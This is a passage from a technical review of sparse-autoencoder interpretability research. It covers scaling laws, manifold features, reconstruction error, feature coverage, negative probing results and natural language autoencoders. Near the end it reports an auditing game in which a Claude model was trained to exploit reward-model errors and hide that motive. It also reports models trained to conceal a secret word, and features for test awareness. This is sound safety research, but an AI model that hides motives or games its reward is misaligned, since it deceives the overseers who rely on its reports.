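Some underlying features can't be represented by a single direction. Language models appear to arrange the days of the week around a circle, for example, a shape researchers call a feature manifold. A few SAE features can span the circle's plane. With more features, each can cover a shorter arc, so fewer need to be active at once and the loss falls a little further. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling until dozens of features tiled it.

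The model represents this gradual gain by letting L(m) fall as m to the power −β. In the best allocation, one more SAE feature must bring the same benefit wherever training assigns it, which gives:

$$m_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If β is larger than α, the gains from tiling diminish quickly, and the number of underlying features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size n. If β is smaller than α, the most common manifolds take up a fixed share of the dictionary, and the number of underlying features found grows only as n to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α). With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many underlying features.

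A single manifold can be enough to cause this. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most common underlying feature was a manifold and all the others were simple. With β far below α, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million underlying features, because about 97 million went to the manifold. The loss falls as a power law in either regime, so we cannot tell from smooth curves like OpenAI's which regime a real dictionary is in.

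Michaud and colleagues leave that question open, but they give a reason for optimism. The slow gains appeared on hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre. Real features vary in strength, so the team also tried points at a range of distances, and the loss then levelled off after about two SAE features per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. The team also looked for signs of tiling in Gemma Scope SAEs. Features packed closely along a manifold should have nearly parallel directions, but few of the features in these SAEs did. In the one SAE where the team examined the closest pairs, one feature in each pair was dead.

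Michaud and colleagues' estimate of α is less helpful. In Gemma Scope SAEs, feature frequency fell with rank to the power of −0.57 to −0.74, from which they infer an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula, frequency is proportional to rank to the power −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative. The frequencies of SAE features also need not match those of the underlying features.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) somewhat weakens the case for optimism. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and examined known manifolds such as colours, temperatures and years. For each manifold, they picked the most useful SAE features one by one and measured how well the chosen group reconstructed it. Reconstruction kept improving well past the number of features that the manifold's dimension requires. Many features covered only part of a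 manifold, and some responded to the last digit of a year.

Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution. It shows that real SAEs do not learn the compact solution that Michaud and colleagues found in their more realistic toy data. However, the dictionaries were only 8 and 16 times as wide as the activation, so it remains unclear whether manifolds would take up most of the features in a dictionary of millions. Testing this would require counting the features assigned to the same manifold as the dictionary grows.

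### What the remaining error contains

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did not at first expect the error to have a floor, since a large enough SAE can reconstruct anything. They suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, down to pure noise. To see how noise would behave, they trained SAEs on random 768-dimensional vectors. The error fell as n^−0.04, where n is the dictionary size, compared with about n^−0.26 for GPT-2 small, whose activations have similar dimensionality. Making the dictionary ten times larger therefore lowers the error by 9% for the random vectors and by 45% for GPT-2 small. A noise component would shrink so slowly that it would look like a floor in any practical experiment.

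Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error directly in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map from each activation to the SAE's error on it. If an SAE lacks a feature, its error contains that feature's direction, and a linear map can often predict that part of the error from the activation. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A similar fit for the size of the error explained 70% to 95% of its variance.

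In the middle layers of Gemma 2, nonlinear error (the part that the map could not predict) stayed roughly constant at a given L0 across dictionaries of very different sizes, while the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew. In the other layers tested, nonlinear error fell somewhat. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues propose that the linear part of the error consists mostly of features the SAE has not yet learned, plus dense structure that no sparse dictionary can capture. They attribute most of the nonlinear part to mistakes the SAE makes when estimating which features are present and how strongly. As a test, they trained new SAEs on each part. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. These differences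 are small, and the method failed a check on sums of random vectors, though it worked on more realistic synthetic data, so the split is only a rough guide to what the error contains.

If this is right, part of the floor comes from the SAE rather than the language model, and a better SAE design might lower it. A more thorough search for the best feature strengths cut total error by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

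In *The Geometric Wall* (May 2026), Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues tested whether the shape of the activations explains these limits. They fitted a scaling law of the same form as OpenAI's to each of the 68 layers in two Gemma 2 models, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. Five-sixths of the way through each model, where OpenAI had taken GPT-4's activations, the exponent of n was within about 0.03 of GPT-4's value. The dependence on n was markedly weaker in the middle layers, so a scaling law fitted to one layer is a poor guide to the rest of the model.

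Scaling was weaker for activations with higher intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways an activation can vary locally, and higher curvature, which measures how far nearby activations depart from a flat surface. In the 9-billion-parameter model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in the scaling exponent between layers. The two properties rise and fall together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also built 150 artificial manifolds to vary them separately. On these manifolds, intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature better predicted the error left at the largest size.

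An SAE reconstructs an activation by adding a few directions together, which can only approximate a curved surface. This would explain why some error persists even without noise in the activations, and it is consistent with the finding by Engels and colleagues that much of the error is not a linear function of the activation. The evidence that the error has a floor is still weak. Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor at only six of the 68 layers, because most layers had SAEs of just two sizes. The dictionaries in the artificial experiment had at most 4,096 features. The Gemma Scope SAEs of different sizes also had different training budgets, which may explain some of the variation in scaling.

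## What larger dictionaries find, miss and are useful for

The features that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet include ones for famous people, countries, sarcasm, sycophancy and deception. Many respond to the same concept in several languages. Some also respond to images, although the team trained the SAEs only on text.

One feature in the 1M dictionary responds to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the team held this feature at a high value while Sonnet processed correct code, Sonnet produced an error message for a nonexistent bug. When they held it at a large negative value on faulty code, Sonnet gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

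### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature, from the 34M dictionary, is named for the Golden Gate Bridge. To check that the name fits, the team asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to rate about 1,000 pieces of text that activated the feature, from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (clearly about it). The strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones included references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. The team also tested the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in various languages, and this feature was the most active on average in every one.

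Templeton and colleagues then held the feature at ten times its highest observed value, and Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the feature affects the model's output as its name suggests, but weaker evidence of its effect on ordinary text, where it never gets near that strength.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post by a researcher who had also trained SAEs, objects that the name fits only the strongest activations. The bridge is irrelevant to the median text that activates the feature, according to Anthropic's own ratings. The post estimates from Anthropic's graph that fewer than 10% of activations are strong enough to fit the name. This matters for monitoring because a developer who stopped an AI system whenever its code-error feature became active would get many false alarms, and would miss some real errors if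 they raised the threshold.

One of the blogger's co-authors replied that strong activations affect the model's output more, so a fair measure would weight each activation by its strength. That is a reasonable defence of the name but doesn't solve the monitoring problem. The co-author also accepted that weak activations have some effect, so anyone using the feature to explain a computation has to account for them.

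The ratings by Claude 3 Opus measure specificity, or how often the concept is present when the feature is active. In July 2024 Anthropic measured sensitivity, or how often a feature is active when its concept is present, by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 snippets of text for each of four concepts. The search found too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The other three features, for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, were inactive on most of the snippets that Claude rated at least 9 out of 10 for relevance. The brain-science feature, for instance, was inactive on a passage about how scar tissue stops nerve fibres from growing.

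Other features covered some of the gaps. A feature for the history of tourist attractions was active in every highly relevant snippet on that subject, and another feature responded near the word "brain", often where the brain-science feature was inactive. Groups of related features therefore seem to represent broad concepts, and a single feature can miss text that fits its name or respond to text that doesn't. Even with groups of features, Anthropic could not account for every clear instance of a concept.

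### How features change as dictionaries grow

The 1M dictionary has one feature for San Francisco. It splits into two features in the 4M dictionary and eleven more specific ones in the 34M dictionary. Nearby features in the 34M dictionary include ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. Larger dictionaries also have features for concepts that smaller ones lack. Near these features, the 4M and 34M dictionaries have a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the 1M dictionary.

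Splitting gives more precise features, but someone who wants the broad concept must find all the features it was split into. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature stops activating on cases that a more specific feature covers. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes countering this with a version of the Matryoshka loss, which trains smaller portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by themselves. This encourages the SAE to keep its general features intact.

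It is less clear how consistently SAEs find a given concept. The blog post compared 22 safety-related features from the 1M dictionary with those Anthropic listed for the 34M dictionary, and found related features for only seven. But another reader pointed out that Anthropic's list was probably not exhaustive, so seven is a minimum.

### Which concepts get a feature

Templeton and colleagues tested coverage by giving Sonnet the name of a concept and taking the five most active features on the name's last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation was specifically about the concept. In the 34M dictionary, the team found features for about 60% of London's boroughs, although Sonnet could list all of them and name tens of streets in many.

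The team then tested how coverage depends on frequency, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts almost always had a feature, but the rarest did not. In each dictionary, the chance of finding a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one over the number of alive features. For the 34M dictionary, which has about 12 million alive features, that threshold is just under one mention in 12 million tokens. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

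This rule is the most useful result in the paper for anyone planning a larger dictionary. However, it is based on single-word names, which are easy to count, and may not hold for abstract concepts such as deception. The SAEs' training text also closely resembled Sonnet's own, so the experiment cannot show whether a concept's frequency in the SAE's data or in Sonnet's matters. If the SAE's data matters, a team can improve coverage of a subject by adding more text about it to that data. The blogger's co-author reports that an SAE trained only on chess data learned only chess features.

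A concept can also be present in the reconstruction without having its own feature. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent by combining features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state".

### The cost of a billion features

By the frequency rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive features, roughly 100 times as many as the largest Sonnet dictionary has. Each training token would then take about 100 times as much compute. If an SAE must see a concept a fixed number of times to learn it, as Templeton and colleagues suppose, the number of training tokens must also grow 100-fold, so total compute rises by a factor of about 10,000.

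If the slower token growth that OpenAI measured still held for a dictionary 100 times larger, training it would take only 20 times as many tokens and about 2,000 times as much total compute.

If the GPT-4 dictionary took about 0.3% of GPT-4's training compute, as estimated earlier, a dictionary 100 times larger would take 6 to 30 times as much compute as training GPT-4. Sparse computation could reduce that by up to a factor of six, but the dictionary would still cover only one layer. Templeton and colleagues similarly conclude that finding all the features in every layer of Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model did.

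Even a billion features might not be enough to cover everything a frontier model represents. In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Chris Olah observed that the 34M dictionary has features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude has information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model may have at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary contains. Memorised passages could add many more.

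Olah called these rare features the "dark matter" of neural networks. (Engels and colleagues later used the phrase for a different quantity, the SAE's reconstruction error.) On this view, most features may be too rare to find, although each would matter less because it is rarely active. Olah wrote that finding them would require a form of dictionary learning that is orders of magnitude more efficient. One candidate is a mixture of experts, which divides the dictionary into blocks and computes only a few of them for each token. Another is to use gradients from the subject model so that the SAE needs fewer examples of each rare feature.

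The argument assumes that a model that knows about a coffee shop has a separate feature for it. The New York example shows that Claude might instead represent the shop by combining more common features. So the argument makes it plausible that many features are missing, but it doesn't establish how many.

### OpenAI's quality tests

Gao and colleagues tried to measure the quality of features directly, mostly in SAEs for GPT-2 small. One test measured how well the best single feature predicted the answers in each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. Another checked whether a simple pattern of tokens could predict when a feature was active. In a third, they switched off one feature at a time and measured how widely the change spread across the model's predictions for different tokens. Switching off a feature affected an effective 10% to 14% of the predictions, compared with about 60% for a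 single entry of the residual stream.

These scores generally improved as the dictionary grew. Allowing more features to be active on each token made token patterns worse at predicting the features, but improved the other two scores until the number of active features approached the width of the activation.

Scale also makes explanations harder to check. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word *stop*" scored well on an earlier automated test because it covers every real activation, even though it also predicts many that never happen. This mistake is more serious in larger dictionaries because their features are more specific. They also acknowledged that many activations of their features, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning.

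The hardest test replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from the 16-million-feature dictionary. GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on a more common measure, the fraction of loss recovered:

$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

L_model is the loss of the unaltered model, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstructions, and L_zero is the loss with zeros in place of the activations. Replacing the whole residual stream with zeros destroys nearly everything the model has computed, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. If the model's normal loss is 2 and zeros raise it to 12, a score of 98.2% means that the reconstructions raise it to 2.18. Language models improve slowly with additional compute, so an increase of this size can undo a large part of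 their training.

A good reconstruction does not guarantee correct features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on synthetic data with known features. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Synthetic data may be harder or easier than a real model's activations, but the result shows that explaining at least 65% of the variance, as the Sonnet dictionaries do, proves little about their features.

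### Negative results on practical tasks

By 2025 researchers were asking whether SAE features helped with anything that simpler methods could not do. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied probes, small classifiers that detect a concept in a model's activations. For each of 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, it compared a probe trained on SAE features from Gemma 2 9B with a logistic regression trained directly on the activations.

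When clean data is plentiful, an SAE probe has little room to outperform a probe trained directly on the activations, because the features contain only information that comes from those activations. Meaningful features might still help when examples are few, unbalanced or mislabelled, by making the right pattern easier to find. The team tested all three conditions, and in each the SAE probes did worse on average than logistic regression.

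Kantamneni and colleagues report in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that SAEs repeatedly looked promising at first, but the advantage disappeared once the team found a strong enough baseline. This is relevant to a comparison by Templeton and colleagues, who found Sonnet features easier to interpret and usually better for steering than probes built from one or a few examples. They left open whether that advantage would matter in practice.

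*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) summarises an evaluation by Wu and colleagues that used 500 concepts. Four baselines, including asking a language model whether the concept was present, detected concepts in Gemma 2 2B better than the SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning were both better for steering than raising the value of an SAE feature.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in March 2025 that it would give SAE research a lower priority. Two of its members had worked on Kantamneni and colleagues' paper. The team had also tried using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, but linear probes did better. Peng and colleagues attribute the decision to negative results of this kind.

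The lower priority applied to fundamental research, and Google DeepMind still hoped other researchers would find Gemma Scope 2 useful. The release puts more emphasis on chat models than the first Gemma Scope did. It contains SAEs with up to a million features, but the team recommends 262,000 for most purposes, about a sixtieth of the number in the GPT-4 dictionary. The team suggests only 16,000 for tracing computations through larger models, to limit the computation required.

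The negative results come from much smaller dictionaries than the largest ones for Sonnet and GPT-4. A larger dictionary might well be better at detecting rare concepts. But logistic regression on the original activations needs no dictionary, so an SAE that only matches its performance is not worth training for that task.

### Finding concepts nobody specified

The strongest reply, from Peng and colleagues, is that SAEs lose on tasks where the researcher already knows which concept to look for and can train a probe or write a prompt for it. SAEs are more useful for finding concepts the researcher doesn't yet know, because they list candidates that nobody has to name first. For example, researchers have used SAE features to generate hypotheses about which concepts in a news headline predict how many readers click on it. Anthropic used a transcoder to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible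 rhymes, such as "rabbit", before it writes the second line of a couplet.

The distinction explains much of the conflicting evidence, but not all of it. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried using SAEs to find spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, which are close to discovery tasks, and simple baselines gave similar results. Peng and colleagues also cite some newer positive results on known concepts, especially where cost matters.

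In June 2026, Anthropic said that it too uses SAEs for discovery. Its researchers start with transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, look for important active features, and then use those features to monitor other transcripts or trace how the behaviour arises. Some of the features represent distress or the model's awareness that it is being tested. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, the team compared contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features.

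The main practical difficulty is the number of activations to read. If 100 features are active on each token, a 2,000-token answer produces 200,000 activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. A much larger dictionary would not fix this, because the difficulty is in reading the features already there. To address it, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. On Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, a judge model chose the new features as the better description of the turn 77% of the time. But they were worse for picking the right turn out of ten candidates, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for ordinary features.

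### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's newer alternative represents activations with short English texts instead of a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the subject model. One turns an activation into a text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards texts that allow a good reconstruction. The trained autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

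This removes the step of naming features after training, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls the slowest and least reliable part of the older approach. A concept also doesn't have to be common enough to get its own feature, because a combination of English words can describe it.

Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

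The most direct comparison with SAEs comes from an auditing game. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in the reward model (the system that scores answers during training) and to hide this motive. An AI agent then tried to discover the motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the new tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the relevant training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools, including SAEs.

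In earlier experiments, agents with an SAE could win this game only if the SAE's training data included the documents used to train the motive into the model. This fits the frequency rule, since an SAE is unlikely to learn a feature for something almost absent from its data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the concern that an SAE trained on those documents may be little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating ones. Their own comparison is not perfectly even, because although they trained both tools on generic text, the natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the altered model and so inherited some knowledge of the documents.

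The explanations can also be false. They sometimes include made-up details about the text the model was reading, and their claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across tokens and confirm them with other methods, including SAE features, which generally agreed with the explanations. The tool also writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, so using it on every token of a long transcript is impractical.

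Results from outside tests have been mixed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used the method to recover the secret word from most of the models that other researchers had trained to conceal one. The method also beat a baseline with no access to activations at detecting emergent misalignment, where narrow training makes a model misbehave more broadly, but it did not beat the best existing methods. Outside researchers can now try both these autoencoders and Gemma Scope 2 on Neuronpedia (2026), a public site for exploring the insides of language models.
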